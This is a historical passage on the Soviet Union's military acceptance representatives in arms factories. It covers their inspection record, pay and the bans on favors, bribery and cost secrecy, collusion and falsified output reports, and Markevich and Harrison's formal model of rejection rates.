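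A field report provides evidence from outside the complaint files. Tank Archives' *Reliability and Repairs in the 2nd Tank Army* (2017) gives figures for an offensive in the second half of July 1943, during the Battle of Kursk. The enemy knocked out 315 of the army's tanks, and another 100 broke down in battle, so breakdowns were about a quarter of the total. Many of the tanks were already well used, so some of the breakdowns must have been due to ordinary wear. None broke down on the march to their starting positions. This is better than a government decree of March 1943 would suggest, since it blamed careless assembly for tanks that failed to complete long marches. But these figures cover only one army, and its march may have been short.

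Simonov judges that Soviet small arms, artillery and mortars were about as good as their German equivalents, but that Soviet tanks and aircraft were weaker, with design faults, unsteady production and short engine lives.

Inspection also differed between gun factories and aircraft and tank plants. Gun factories had followed detailed inspection rules since the First World War and test-fired every rifle, machine gun and cannon. Aircraft and tank plants often sent machines to their final tests with faults that inspectors had found but nobody had fixed. Simonov concludes that factory and military inspectors together stopped obvious defects but could not stop hidden ones, which appeared only in training or combat. In one such case, prosecutors investigated factory no. 183 in June 1942 over bad armor plate for 173 T-34s.

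A factory representative also could not refuse a tank for a weakness that its specification allowed, such as a short engine life. In early 1943 the standard Soviet tank engine lasted an average of 120 hours in a tank, while the German Panther's engine was rated for 700. The difference mattered less than it seems, because few tanks survived long enough to wear out.

The most dramatic figures on aircraft are the least trustworthy. In 1946 a military court convicted the aircraft industry minister, the commander of the air force and several other officials of sending defective planes to the front. The case rested on a report to Stalin by the security minister, Viktor Abakumov. He listed more than 45,000 missed sorties, 756 accidents and 305 crashes caused by equipment faults between November 1942 and February 1946. He also alleged that the air force's purchasing administration had pressured the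 representatives at one plant in 1944, and that about 2,000 Yak-9U fighters reached the troops with known defects as a result. Historians know the report only through the account of one researcher who saw it, and the authorities overturned the convictions after Stalin's death. Simonov thinks it is impossible to tell how much of the report was true.

Some of the people inspected thought the representatives did good. Boris Vannikov, who ran the armament and then the munitions ministry, wrote in his memoirs that military acceptance had kept weapon quality from falling during the war. He had little to gain from praising the army's inspectors, though as a former minister he may have wanted readers to think well of the weapons he had supplied.

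### Whether representatives made weapons better than civilian goods

Émigrés and Western analysts generally thought that Soviet weapons came closer to world standards than Soviet civilian goods. Military representatives are an obvious explanation, since civilian buyers had no one with the right to refuse goods for them and usually had to take what they were given.

The economic historian Paul Gregory found in the archives that plans for arms deliveries failed more often than civilian plans, and by wider margins, even though arms orders had first claim on scarce supplies. Harrison and Markevich take this as a sign that the military representatives were refusing some of the shoddy goods that a civilian factory could have counted toward its plan.

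The argument is plausible, but arms plans also failed for other reasons. Some were in trouble before production began because factories declined the contracts. At the end of 1938 the defense industry minister asked the government to cut 532 million rubles, more than 4 percent, from the year's planned deliveries, partly because the army had not managed to place all its orders. Weapons also changed faster than most civilian products in the 1930s, and new models are harder to deliver on time.

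Arms plants also had first pick of skilled workers and good materials, so they might have made better goods even without the representatives. Harrison and Simonov credit the representatives with enforcing higher standards, but say they could not have succeeded without this privileged supply. They think it also helps explain why a later attempt to copy the system in civilian industry failed, since not every factory could have first pick.

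The two explanations are hard to separate because military production usually had both advantages. Mikhail Agursky and Hannes Adomeit described plants that made much the same product in three grades, the best for the military, the second-best for export and the lowest for ordinary Soviet customers. Each grade could have its own assembly line and work crew, and crews on military work earned more. The military version had to pass a stricter inspection, but better-paid workers had also made it.

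A KPK audit in 1937 found that at some factories up to half the footwear that military representatives had accepted was substandard. Each representative covered four to six factories, sometimes more, so none could be checked systematically. This suggests that inspection helped only when there were enough inspectors. But light industry also had lower priority than the arms industry for materials, so poor leather may have been as much to blame as the shortage of inspectors.

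The shell cases of 1940 come closest to separating the effect of military inspection from the effect of better staff and materials. The same workers had made them all from the same supplies, and the factory's own OTK had already checked them, so any advantage in staff and materials was already reflected in their quality. The military representative still scrapped another 10.5 percent. This is good evidence that he improved what the army received, but weaker evidence that he made the factory work better. Factory no. 183 improved enormously for reasons that had little to do with inspection.

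The improvement was expensive. Stansfield Turner, who directed the CIA in the late 1970s, described the Soviet method as "brute force", meaning that factories produced a great deal and inspectors rejected much of it. A country that gave priority to arms could afford to work this way in one part of its economy.

### What the archives leave out

Most of these cases are on record because something went wrong. KPK opened a file when a factory missed its plan or someone complained, so it had nothing to investigate when a representative simply accepted sound goods. Markevich (2011), in *How Much Control is Enough?*, found that Stalin deliberately limited the size of his control system on several occasions and encouraged whistle-blowing to keep its costs down. KPK therefore depended partly on what people chose to report, and it was more likely to notice a factory with a bitter feud than one where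 the representative and the director had agreed to overlook defects.

The files are still good evidence that representatives used their power. Reports of large refusals come from the 1930s and 1940s, from several branches of the arms industry, and from people with opposing interests. Officials who wanted to discredit a representative accused him of refusing too much, which confirms at least that he refused some weapons.

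They are much less useful for judging how common bad weapons were. Simonov searched the open correspondence of the State Defense Committee, which ran the war effort, for complaints about batches of 100 or more machines. He found too few to say whether such failures were systematic. Large bad batches may have been rare, or complaints about them may have gone elsewhere. If the representative at factory no. 183 was right about how few defects units reported, even a complete set of complaints would miss most defects.

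Harrison and Simonov call their evidence "a view from above" because it relies heavily on the army's efforts to understand and control its suppliers. Markevich and Harrison had records from both sides, but mostly used them to collect examples. They give no average rejection rate for the arms industry. The only factory for which they give figures over several years is factory no. 183, and those figures come from the factory's own history.

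## Independence from the factory: pay, favors and access to information

A factory could get its weapons past a strict military representative by making them better or by persuading him to accept worse ones. Harrison and Simonov point out that persuading him sometimes took fewer resources. Finding a flat for one officer might require much less from a director than a month of slower, more careful work.

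The army tried to make sure its inspectors needed nothing that a factory could give or withhold. It succeeded fairly well with salaries and much less well with housing, and for decades it failed to get reliable figures on costs.

### Bonuses, flats and furniture

In August 1933 Genrikh Iagoda, then deputy chief of the secret police, reported on the bonus funds that arms factories were setting up for the military representatives who inspected their goods. The practice had become common. The bonuses usually depended on how much output the representatives passed, and Iagoda observed that this "naturally" weakened their attention to quality. Managers also earned bonuses for meeting output targets, so the funds gave the inspectors the same incentive as the managers they inspected.

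The statute of September 1, 1934, made the defense ministry pay the whole cost of its acceptance staff and forbade those staff to take rewards of any kind from industry. Managers could still offer services in kind and write to the defense ministry to praise a representative they liked.

In April 1938 the defense minister, Kliment Voroshilov, issued an angry order forbidding military representatives to use "absolutely any" personal services from the factories where they worked, such as flats, furniture and cars. They also could not take payment from a factory for testing its products. Voroshilov refused to hear any more requests from managers that the ministry reward its representatives. The statute of July 1939 repeated the ban on payments and favors.

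The managers' letters may have threatened representatives' independence more than the furniture did. The army decided on promotions, but if it took managers' praise into account, a representative could help his career by being easy to work with and hurt it by rejecting much of the factory's output.

Markevich and Harrison take the three bans as a sign that factories did make such payments. That seems right, particularly for 1938, since Voroshilov is unlikely to have listed furniture and cars if nobody had been supplying them. The 1939 ban is weaker evidence because its drafters may have copied the earlier rule. The bans do not show how many representatives took favors, or whether those who did became more lenient. It is also unclear how hard the ministry tried to enforce them. Markevich and Harrison say the ministry may have issued decrees against corruption without fighting it in practice.

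Voroshilov's order would have been difficult to obey in full because representatives depended on the factories for housing, offices and consumer goods. If the army had no housing near a factory, the director was the obvious person for an officer to ask. Markevich and Harrison note that it may have been hard to tell a corrupt favor from the normal privileges of the position. A director could also put pressure on a representative without offering him anything, for instance by being slow to find him a better flat.

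### Higher pay as protection

In 1938 the army also cut representatives' workload and raised their pay to the level of the factory's own inspectors in the OTK, later raising it higher. Before 1938 they had evidently earned less than the OTK staff whose work they were supposed to check, which would have made a factory bonus more tempting.

By 1947 the pay gap had reversed, and the military representatives' staff earned more than OTK staff. At a meeting of OTK chiefs that October, one speaker said that a senior military employee responsible for a single product earned 1,400 to 1,500 rubles a month, while an OTK deputy chief in charge of 17 workshops earned 1,350 and the OTK head of one workshop earned 900. Another speaker said that OTK staff at his factory averaged 400 rubles, including bonuses, while the representatives' hired employees got 600 and the officers up to 2,000. Both men wanted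 more pay for their own departments and probably chose comparisons that helped their case, but they agreed that the military side was paid more.

Higher pay makes an inspector harder to bribe because he has less need of extra money and more to lose if someone catches him taking it. At the second factory, a hired inspector who lost his post with the army and moved to the OTK would have earned a third less. A bribe would have had to make up for the risk of losing 200 rubles a month for years, as well as the risk of prison. Harrison and Markevich think that the representatives' privileged position was important in making them hard to corrupt. The higher pay also attracted better people. One OTK chief complained that the army was getting the more skilled and disciplined staff because it paid more.

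This protection was weaker for the lower grades. Simonov counts 1,300 servicemen and 13,029 civilian employees on the artillery administration's acceptance staff in May 1942. If 1947 pay is any guide, the civilians, who made up nine-tenths of the staff, had a much smaller pay advantage over the OTK than the officers did. They also had no military career to protect, and those the army had hired locally might later want a job at the factory.

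It also matters who sets the salary, as a comparison with Poland shows. Poland copied the Soviet system after the Second World War. Checinski (1981) describes the Polish version in *A Comparison of the Polish and Soviet Armaments Decisionmaking Systems*, drawing on his own service in Polish military counterintelligence and on interviews with former officials. The industrial ministry that ran the factory paid the military representatives and included the expense in the cost of the weapons it sold to the army. But the military commands decided how much each representative earned, which protected him from the factory's managers. They had no influence over his pay, so they tried to win him over with gifts and summer holidays instead.

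### Bribes

Markevich and Harrison found only one specific case of bribery in the archives. In 1936 the military representative at factory no. 70 reported that its director, Davydov, had offered him cash to accept substandard weapons. Davydov wanted standards lowered for an urgent order of aerial munitions for the Spanish Civil War. The party's control commission (KPK) confirmed the story and found that he had tried to bribe other representatives too. On November 29 a KPK official reported the matter to Stalin and four other leaders, and four days later the minister of heavy industry issued a decree on it. Davydov lost his job and his party membership and was sent before the courts, although the evidence against him was circumstantial.

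Markevich and Harrison infer from the leaders' personal involvement that such cases were exceptional. They may be right, but the leaders would probably have paid attention to an arms shipment to Spain anyway. The case also came to light because a representative refused the money. If he had taken it, neither man would have had reason to report it. KPK's investigators uncovered Davydov's other attempts, which suggests that some of the representatives he approached had kept quiet.

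Apart from this case, the auditors' files contain almost nothing about factories paying representatives, although they include many examples of illegal payments to factory managers and local party leaders. Markevich and Harrison offer several explanations. The defense ministry may have tolerated bribery. Representatives may have been honest, perhaps because they valued their good pay and light workload more than anything a factory could offer. The evidence may also be in files that historians could not see. When they wrote, the defense ministry had not handed over the records of its military prosecutor and courts-martial from the 1930s onward. Many state control files on the arms industry were still secret, and the files of the secret police department that covered the industry were missing from its archive.

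The missing files matter a great deal here, because an officer accused of taking a bribe would probably have been court-martialed. But KPK's auditors were willing to record illegal payments, and they often investigated factories because of disputes over quality. If factories had routinely paid representatives to accept bad goods, the auditors would probably have found more than one case. The scarcity of recorded cases is therefore decent evidence that bribery wasn't routine, though occasional bribes could still have gone unrecorded.

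Other evidence is mixed. Stepanov (2013), in *О коррупции в авиационной промышленности СССР в 1930-х*, found numerous cases of corruption in the Soviet aircraft industry, along with informal ties based on clans, though this does not mean that the military representatives at aircraft plants took part. But according to a review from October 1935, contractors in Italy had offered the Soviet military's purchasing agents there bribes to accept substandard goods, and the agents had refused.

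Harrison and Markevich cite this review in their 2008 paper, where they state flatly that the representatives "were not corrupt". Their 2006 study had left open the possibility that closed files would show otherwise, and a review of agents in Italy does little to rule that out. That refusal and the one at factory no. 70 both came before the 1938 pay rise, so the rise cannot explain either.

Poland used surveillance as well as pay to keep its military representatives independent of the factories. Military counterintelligence had to approve every representative's appointment, and a security service cell in each factory watched his dealings with the managers. But Checinski writes that the security staff sometimes became accomplices and overlooked poor quality, because part of their pay depended on the factory's meeting its plans. This made them less independent of the factory than the representative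 was.

### Costs hidden behind secrecy

Military representatives were supposed to check the cost of weapons as well as their quality. From the mid-1920s the government wanted the army to pay firm prices, set in advance from planned costs plus a 3 percent markup. This required cost figures from the factories, which explained not supplying them by saying that it was too early to tell, that they had not had enough time, or that the figures were secret. In December 1931 Tukhachevskii, by then the army's chief of armament, said the greatest difficulty over prices was industry's failure to provide properly supported calculations.

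In September 1935 the head of KPK's military and naval group reported that factories were using official secrecy to exclude representatives from pricing. He called the practice widespread, though he gave only one example, which can't show how common it was. The example was V-10, apparently an explosive or chemical agent, which cost at most 70,000 rubles a ton to make. The defense ministry was paying 123,900. The price with the permitted markup would have been no more than 72,100, so the ministry was overpaying by at least 51,800 rubles a ton. In 1937 the finance minister, Grin'ko, confirmed that factories were keeping basic cost data from representatives on grounds of secrecy.

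It was a weak excuse, since the same representatives were entitled to inspect the factory's preparations for war. But the delay helped the factory, which could keep delivering at provisional prices. The army could also do less about the figures the later it saw them.

In September 1937 the government ordered the factories to supply cost data on request and to let military representatives check the data against the original documents. Grin'ko had already warned that access to the main contractor's books would not be enough. Subcontractors did not normally offer evidence of their costs, and the contractor did not ask for it because it could pass their prices on to the army. In August 1961 a senior economic official still complained of margins of 30 to 40 percent in the arms industry, where the rules allowed 3 percent. He blamed inflated cost forecasts that nobody had checked afterward.

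Boris Vannikov, the former armament minister, gave a more favorable account in his memoirs. He wrote that representatives checked the preliminary and final cost calculations and could put financial pressure on factories that broke the agreed terms. This fairly describes their formal rights, but because he had run the industry, he was perhaps less likely to dwell on how factories got around them.

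Factories could hide their costs more easily than the quality of their guns. The costs were in the factory's own accounts, but a representative could measure a gun and fire it. Tests did not reveal every defect, but they gave him evidence that did not come from the factory. The factory could not deliver a gun until he had inspected it, so delaying an inspection put its plan at risk, whereas delay in a price dispute usually worked in its favor. According to Harrison and Simonov, managers therefore shut the representative out of matters of cost and tried to influence him on quality, because they had to let him inspect the guns.

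### Denouncing the representative

Managers who could not win a representative over could challenge his decisions. Under the model contract for 1940 between the defense and armament ministries, a factory had five days to object in writing to a refusal, and the two sides would then meet. If the meeting failed, the factory could complain to party or government bodies, or even to the press. In the late 1930s, managers could also complain to the secret police.

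On April 20, 1938, during Stalin's Great Terror, a workshop chief at aircraft factory no. 153 wrote to Nikolai Ezhov, the head of the secret police, to accuse the factory's military representative, Mikhailov, of sabotage. He said Mikhailov was deliberately scrapping sound products and had threatened to halt the factory until it learned to follow the blueprints exactly and to work with new equipment that it did not have. He added that factory no. 21 was supplying similar products of lower quality and that its military representative had not objected.

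Some of the charges could describe an inspector doing his job. Checking work against the blueprints was one of Mikhailov's duties, and the comparison with factory no. 21 might equally mean that the representative there was too lenient. But the defense industry ministry, which held the inquiry, had an interest in blaming him for the factory's poor work. By May 10 it had upheld the charges and accused him of ties to people already under arrest as "enemies of the people". It also called for a special commission to investigate.

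It is unclear from the archives what happened to Mikhailov. By some accounts, ministries often set up such commissions to suppress criticism. Other inquiries sided with the representative, as at factory no. 188 in 1946, but the artillery administration took part in that one, while Mikhailov's first investigators all came from the supplier's side. The army could protect a representative's salary from a hostile factory, but it could not stop the factory's staff from writing to Ezhov. Other representatives who heard about the case would have had reason to be careful.

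### Whether factories captured their inspectors

Scholars disagreed about collusion well before the archives opened. In 1978 Agursky and Adomeit rejected the idea, while Arthur Alexander suggested that when a factory fell short one month and caught up the next, the representative might adjust the books to show that it had met its plan in both. The factory would keep its bonuses, and the army would get its weapons and stay on good terms with the managers. Holloway similarly described the director and representative as a "family group". Alexander and Holloway were both describing cooperation that did the army little harm and might even help it.

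Harrison and Simonov were more pessimistic, arguing that factories pursued "regulatory capture", meaning that managers tried to win over the inspectors and sometimes succeeded. Markevich and Harrison later concluded that most representatives were loyal to the army. But they confirmed Alexander's claim that representatives helped factories report output that did not yet exist, and found that the representatives' own superiors often approved.

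Harrison worked on both studies, and much of the change in emphasis comes from the sources. The earlier study relied mainly on decrees and high-level memoranda, which are good evidence of what worried the leadership. The later one used many more files on individual factories, which record representatives refusing goods and quarrelling with managers. At a meeting in 1937, one speaker described relations between the factories and the military's representatives as "unbearable". Representatives knew that managers thought of them as "blunderers" and "formalists". This hostility is hard to reconcile with general capture, although a representative on friendly terms with the director would have left fewer complaints in the files.

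Emigrants also told Alexander about postwar cases in which representatives went to prison for covering up defects in tank turrets and the welded structures of submarines. Harrison and Simonov could not say whether these cases were exceptional or many others had gone undetected. Checinski, citing Vannikov's memoirs, mentions a tacit agreement with representatives that let producers ignore an order from Stalin about making submachine guns. If he read the memoirs correctly, representatives could collude with producers even against Stalin's orders without being bribed.

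The two views also fit different years. Capture is most plausible around 1933, when factories paid representatives according to how much they accepted and the army paid them less than OTK staff earned. The case for loyalty is stronger by the 1940s, when the army had banned those bonuses and raised representatives' pay. But loyal representatives still accepted defective weapons, and the factory's records would look the same whether they accepted a tank as a favor to the director or because the army needed tanks.

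## Why honest inspectors accepted defective weapons

Harrison and Markevich think representatives relaxed the defense ministry's standards mainly because the army needed weapons. The representatives were loyal to the armed forces, and so could not reject everything that industry supplied. An officer who accepted a bad tank for this reason did not have to hide it from the army, as he would have if he had accepted it as a favor to the factory director. In several well-documented cases, officers' superiors knew what they were doing and approved.

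These officers were not independent of the customer, their own army. The bans on bonuses and favors protected them from the factory's influence by making them depend on the army, which was waiting for the weapons.

### Why a loyal inspector gives way

Each time the army's representative rejected a weapon, some unit had to wait while the factory repaired or replaced it. A rifle with a poor finish is more useful to a soldier than no rifle. An inspector who cared only about the army's interests would therefore have accepted some defective weapons, and more of them when the army was short of weapons.

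In the late 1930s the army was expanding fast. On March 15, 1938, Kaganovich, the defense industry minister, asked Voroshilov, the defense minister, to accept 200 unfinished aircraft. Markevich and Harrison do not report Voroshilov's answer, but Kaganovich evidently thought he might agree. Two weeks later the air force complained to Kaganovich about numerous defects in its I-16 fighters and UTI-4 trainers, which military representatives had already passed, and asked the factories to send repair crews to the units.

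The army could rarely buy its aircraft from another factory. Designers competed to have their aircraft adopted, but planners saw no reason to create rival factories except as strategic insurance.

The army also needed the factory's goodwill to get its next order accepted. In 1938 factory no. 145, the only producer of one type of artillery lubricator, refused the army's contract because it was rebuilding the workshop. It then began selling off the unique equipment needed to make the part. According to Harrison and Markevich, the government typically did nothing when the army asked it to force a factory to take an order. A representative who rejected defective lubricators at such a plant could leave the army with none the next year.

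His superiors could have told him to hold out anyway, but they had their own purchasing plans to fulfill. If he refused a month's aircraft, the head of his purchasing administration had to explain why the air force had not received them. At the 1947 meeting of chiefs of the OTK, the factories' own inspection departments, one speaker disagreed with colleagues who thought it impossible to reach agreement with the military representatives. He knew from experience how far the representatives would compromise, because his department had to get goods past them. He said that they were state officials too and were responsible for equipment orders "to the same extent".

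Industry could also appeal to the representative's superiors. In November 1945 the armament ministry asked the artillery administration to instruct its representative at factory no. 8 to accept, as a special case, systems lubricated with uncertified gun oil. In December it asked the administration to accept items whose lubricators did not match the specification. Industry kept asking for exceptions after the war, when there was no longer a front to supply, because the officials it asked still had delivery plans.

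For these reasons, refusal worked best for short periods. A representative could reject a batch, or even a whole month's output, and this would hurt the factory immediately. But the longer he refused, the more the army suffered, and Markevich and Harrison point out that he could not go on buying nothing. A director who understood this could wait for him to give in.

Managers often blamed poor quality on poor supplies, and a representative could sometimes help them get better materials instead of accepting lower standards. In 1928 one official described taking scarce raw materials from the stocks set aside for wartime mobilization and letting industry replace them over the following months. The factory could then do better work, but the army had a smaller reserve until the materials were replaced.

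The army tried to stop some of these appeals. In January 1939 an artillery officer told the armament ministry that the head of his administration would no longer discuss output scrapped because a factory had violated the production process. Markevich and Harrison doubt that such declarations had much effect. The factories knew that the head of the artillery administration still needed guns.

### The unfinished aircraft of factory no. 39

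In December 1939 KPK, the Communist Party's control commission, issued a decree accusing the senior military representative at aircraft factory no. 39 and a regional military engineer of routinely accepting unfinished aircraft on the factory's written guarantees and leaving the aircraft's weapons unchecked. As a result, the air force put into service planes with machine guns that did not work and bombers whose engines became too cold in level flight. The factory had also made rivets from iron instead of chrome-molybdenum, and the acceptance officers had silently agreed.

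Accepting aircraft in exchange for written guarantees could look reasonable at the time. The factory could count the aircraft toward its plan, the air force got its planes, and the representative had the factory's promise. But by accepting the aircraft, he gave up his main sanction, since he could no longer threaten to refuse them if the factory was slow to keep that promise.

KPK also accused Efimov, the head of the air force's purchasing administration, of doing nothing to restore order and suppressing criticism of the defects. It said he had called the communists who complained "cry-babies" and threatened to dismiss them. Efimov was one of the defense ministry's top supply officials. Markevich and Harrison reason that if this was his attitude, factory no. 39 cannot have been the only such case.

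That seems likely, since his administration had representatives at other aircraft plants who would have known what he thought of people who made trouble over defects. The charges came from auditors whose job was to find someone at fault, and Efimov may have had a better defense than their decree shows. But the charges were for tolerating bad work and, as Markevich and Harrison report them, did not include bribery. A representative in this position did not need a bribe to accept defective aircraft, because his own chief wanted them accepted.

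### Counting next month's weapons

Representatives gave way more easily on delivery dates than on quality. Soviet managers about to miss a plan could report goods they had not yet made, collect their bonuses, and finish the work the next month. Russians called these imaginary goods *pripiski*, or "add-ons". *Pripiski (plan fraud)* (Harrison 2016) classes the practice as a form of accounting fraud specific to communist command economies.

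A factory could not easily do this alone, because its customer knew what had arrived. In an arms factory, the military representative must have known, since he accepted the goods. Yet of all the cases KPK uncovered, representatives had reported only two. One was a late order for gas protection equipment in September 1941, for which the supplier got a new deadline and no penalty. The other concerned "deception and irregularities" at an electrical factory in 1943.

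More often, military representatives helped factories misreport their output. In 1944 the representative at an armament factory and its director signed a cable reporting that the factory had fulfilled 101.5 percent of its April program. Both men knew this was false, because the figure included part of the May program. Senior army and industry officials had approved the report by April 30. The defense ministry's official said he had approved similar arrangements before to avoid disrupting the plan and the supply of the troops.

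A false report protected the factory from the lost bonuses and investigations that followed a missed plan, but it gave soldiers no extra weapons, so his explanation seems odd at first. However, an official who expected the missing weapons within a few weeks might well have thought that an investigation would only delay them further.

Tank factories did the same. In late 1942 a KPK officer found that the Uralmash factory had reported large amounts of imaginary output for three months running. The minister and his deputy had ordered the false reports, and the military representative had gone along with most of them. Elsewhere, an armament factory typically used 5 to 20 days of the next month to finish the work it had already reported.

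*Forging Success* (Harrison 2010) describes how such a debt built up at tank factory no. 255 in Chelyabinsk. On August 31, 1943, the factory reported that it had fulfilled its August plan, but it did not finish the work until September 15. That left half of September for September's tanks, and at the end of the month the factory still had 44 percent of them to make. On October 2 it reported 100.3 percent fulfillment, and it finished the September plan on October 15. The regional party authorities knew about the shortfall and helped conceal it. The tank minister then awarded the factory third prize in a national competition. The workers knew they had not earned it and began to grumble, which is probably how the deception came out.

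Harrison compares this to insurance because the customer shares the supplier's risk by keeping quiet about a shortfall. The customer usually does this to preserve goodwill, and both expect the supplier to catch up. Nearly all the wartime cases in the party's records of fraud investigations were of this kind. The damage to the army was limited. Weapons arrived weeks late, but the factory had to make up the shortfall, so Markevich and Harrison think reports that hid shortfalls could not have inflated annual totals by much.

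Britain's wartime aircraft ministry did something similar, counting planes that were awaiting a flight test along with those it had delivered. Austin Robinson, a former senior official in the Ministry of Production, told Harrison in a letter that some of these planes were far from finished and a few had no wings. The British officials also had monthly targets to meet, though they did not have to fear Stalin.

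Harrison and Markevich see the Soviet false reports as part of the bargain in which the army accepted fewer weapons in exchange for better ones. Such a bargain was risky for the director, because he would be admitting to a shortfall that anyone could count, and the army might later denounce him to Stalin. The representative's signature on a false report would have reduced this risk, because the representative could not expose the director without exposing himself.

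The theory fits the way representatives behaved, but Harrison and Markevich cite no case in which a director promised better weapons in exchange for a signature. Representatives may have been strict about quality and lenient about dates for the simpler reason that a defective tank can fail in battle, while a sound one that arrives two weeks late still works. An officer who cared about the troops might have made the same choice without getting anything from the factory.

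### The risks of accepting and refusing

A representative who accepted bad goods had little to fear from the army. Markevich and Harrison found that representatives were almost never punished for it, even when aircraft crashed and people died. The artillery's 1927 statute on technical acceptance made no provision for an inspector passing substandard goods, so it set no penalty. The statute is weak evidence about later rules because it predates the modern post. The lack of recorded punishments over the next two decades is better evidence that representatives were safe from the army.

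There were exceptions, including representatives who, according to emigrants, went to prison for covering up defects. The aircraft trial of 1946 was aimed at much more senior officials. Aleksei Shakhurin, the former aircraft industry minister, was sentenced to seven years. According to orlova-center.ru's *People's Commissar of the Aviation Industry*, the court found that he had ordered defective aircraft into service "in collusion with the command of the Air Force". The alleged collusion was much the same as the cooperation between supplier and customer at factory no. 39. But a single trial after the war could hardly have taught ordinary representatives which defects to refuse.

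False reports were officially riskier to file. In July 1946 a secret government decree called them a "criminal, anti-state practice", and courts across the country held 160 trials over the next year. But the campaign covered the whole economy and soon faded. Harrison finds that the authorities normally tolerated such fraud.

Refusing goods could bring criticism much faster. In 1940 KPK reported on aircraft factory no. 126, where the representative had found many defects that the OTK had missed. Its auditors criticized both him and the OTK for "a tendency to over-insurance", and complained that disputes over parts not matching the blueprints dragged on for weeks. Less than a year earlier, KPK had condemned the officers at factory no. 39 for being too lenient.

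Both criticisms may have been fair, since one factory could have had a lax inspector and the other an overcautious one. A representative who heard about both would have learned that the auditors could blame him for a defect or for a delay, which was easier to see, but he still would not have known how strict to be.

The war increased the pressure to accept defective weapons. In July 1943 KPK surveyed the representatives' work and demanded that they decide "in most cases" whether a departure from the standard was acceptable, so as not to delay goods for the front. Although this only required them to make a decision, refusing would have delayed the goods, so the demand pushed them toward acceptance. KPK belonged to neither the army nor industry and could have backed a strict inspector against both, but it put the same pressure on him as the factory director did.

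### Supply officers against combat officers

When the army's supply officers compromised with industry, the dispute over quality moved inside the army. Supply officers shared responsibility for how many weapons the army received, so they felt obliged to accept some defects that could be intolerable to the combat officers who had to fight with those weapons.

In July 1930, within months of the statute that created the modern representatives, Uborevich, the chief of armament, alleged that the acceptance staff were covering up industry's poor work. He complained that the purchasing administrations had stopped sending him reports on quality, and he ordered them to report monthly. Even the official in charge of supply could go without reports on what his own administrations had accepted, so this was not simply a quarrel between the troops and their suppliers.

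Combat officers usually learned of a defect after the representative had approved the weapon, so their complaints were evidence against him and gave him a reason to deny the defect. The army had stationed a representative at factory no. 39 to find defects, but when units began to report accidents, he dismissed the reports as unverified rumors. Markevich and Harrison think that by then he had no choice but to defend his earlier decisions to the end.

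His chief had the same reason. A combat officer could not give orders to a representative, who answered to the purchasing administration. A complaint about a bad aircraft was also a complaint about the administration that had bought it. That would explain why Efimov threatened the communists who criticized the defects, whatever he privately thought of the planes.

Some combat officers remembered the results bitterly. A senior officer responsible for armored equipment recalled a battle on the Stalingrad front in which the two sides had about equal numbers of tanks, but only a quarter of the Soviet tanks took part, "say, 100 out of 400". The army had counted all of them as delivered. His figures were round, and bad workmanship may not have been the only reason the rest stayed out.

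Supply officers were probably more lenient about clothing and footwear than about weapons. KPK's 1937 audit of army boots found that the supply administration had "systematically tolerated" lower requirements for soles and materials. In 1940, it found representatives in the textile and light industries still accepting substandard goods on a massive scale. One reason may be that the two sides' rights and duties remained undefined, because the ministry of light industry was still considering draft rules after two years. Supply officers may also have found defective boots easier to ignore than defects that could crash an aircraft.

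### A model of the compromise

Markevich and Harrison's model of rejection rates shows how a compromise like this could last for years without either side winning. In each period *t*, industry offers the army one unit of goods with average quality q(t). The army expects quality e(t) and refuses a share r(t) of what it is offered. Three rules connect them:

- r(t) = β × (e(t) − q(t))
- e(t) = q(t−1) + γ
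- q(t) = m + α × r(t−1)

The number β, between 0 and 1, measures how strictly the army responds to disappointing quality. Markevich and Harrison set it below 1 because a buyer in a seller's market accepts some disappointing goods to keep the supplier's goodwill. A value below 1 therefore represents the leniency of a loyal representative.

In the second rule, γ is the improvement that the army expects each time. Soviet planners set output targets similarly, by adding to whatever a factory had just achieved. Under the army's rule, a factory can lower what the army expects next time by doing poor work now.

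In the third rule, m is the quality industry would choose if nothing were rejected, and α measures how strongly industry reacts to the last rejection rate.

Once quality stops changing, the army refuses a share βγ of the goods, and quality stays at m + αβγ.

If α is 0.5, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25, the army refuses 20 percent of the goods (0.8 × 0.25), and quality settles 0.10 above the minimum (0.5 × 0.20). Doubling γ to 0.5 raises refusals to 40 percent and quality to 0.20 above the minimum.

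| | γ = 0.25 | γ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Share refused | 20% | 40% |
| Share the army receives | 80% | 60% |
| Quality above the minimum | 0.10 | 0.20 |

The army has doubled the improvement in quality, but it now gets 60 weapons out of every 100 instead of 80, a quarter fewer. A peacetime army might be glad to make that exchange, but an army losing tanks faster than it could replace them might not. Its purchasing chiefs would then have good reason to tell their representatives to lower their standards.

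The army and the factory take time to reach a steady state. Suppose the army has been accepting everything and quality is at the minimum. With the first set of numbers, the army rejects 20 percent of the goods in the first period, 12 percent in the second, 23 percent in the third and 16 percent in the fourth. The rate swings because the factory improves quality after a high rejection rate and lets it slip after a low one. The swings gradually shrink, and the rate approaches 20 percent. Markevich and Harrison describe a smoother climb than their equations produce from this starting point.

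The swings shrink only if αβ is below one half, and in the example it is 0.4. If the factory reacted more strongly, with α at 0.7, αβ would be 0.56 and each swing would be larger than the last. βγ also has to stay below 1, because the army cannot refuse more than it is offered. Both conditions limit how much quality the army can get by being strict.

Markevich and Harrison argue that the army and industry never agree on a quality that the army would accept in full because refusals are useful to both. The army refuses goods to show that it is serious about standards. Industry tolerates some refusals to show that the standards are hard to meet, which keeps the army's expectations down. In later work, they add that the government revised plans and contracts every year and that weapons changed quickly, so neither side had much chance to learn what the other would settle for.

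In the model, the army also never learns from disappointment. It expects quality to improve by γ in every period, even after quality has stopped rising. This unrealistic expectation keeps quality above the minimum, because if the army gave up and set γ at zero, refusals would stop and quality would fall back.

All these numbers are illustrative. Nobody has estimated α, β or γ from Soviet records, and quality has no natural unit, so an improvement of 0.10 means nothing outside the example. The model also assumes that the army can see the quality of everything it is offered, but some defects were hidden.

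The model also leaves out late deliveries and false reports, because it assumes that industry always offers exactly one unit of goods. Harrison and Markevich cover these problems in their later model of bargaining over fewer but better weapons.

The model also leaves out war. At tank factory no. 183, representatives retested fewer tanks during the war, yet quality rose, largely because the workers gained experience. In the model, this would be an increase in m, which is held fixed. Representing war as greater leniency by the army would give the opposite result. If β fell from 0.8 to 0.2, with γ at 0.25, the army would refuse only 5 percent of the goods, and quality would drop to 0.025 above the minimum.

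Finally, the army in the model is a single buyer with a single value of β. In the real army, the representative worked for Efimov, who wanted a low β, while the pilots who flew Efimov's aircraft would have chosen a higher one.

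## Attempts to extend or cut back the Soviet system after 1985

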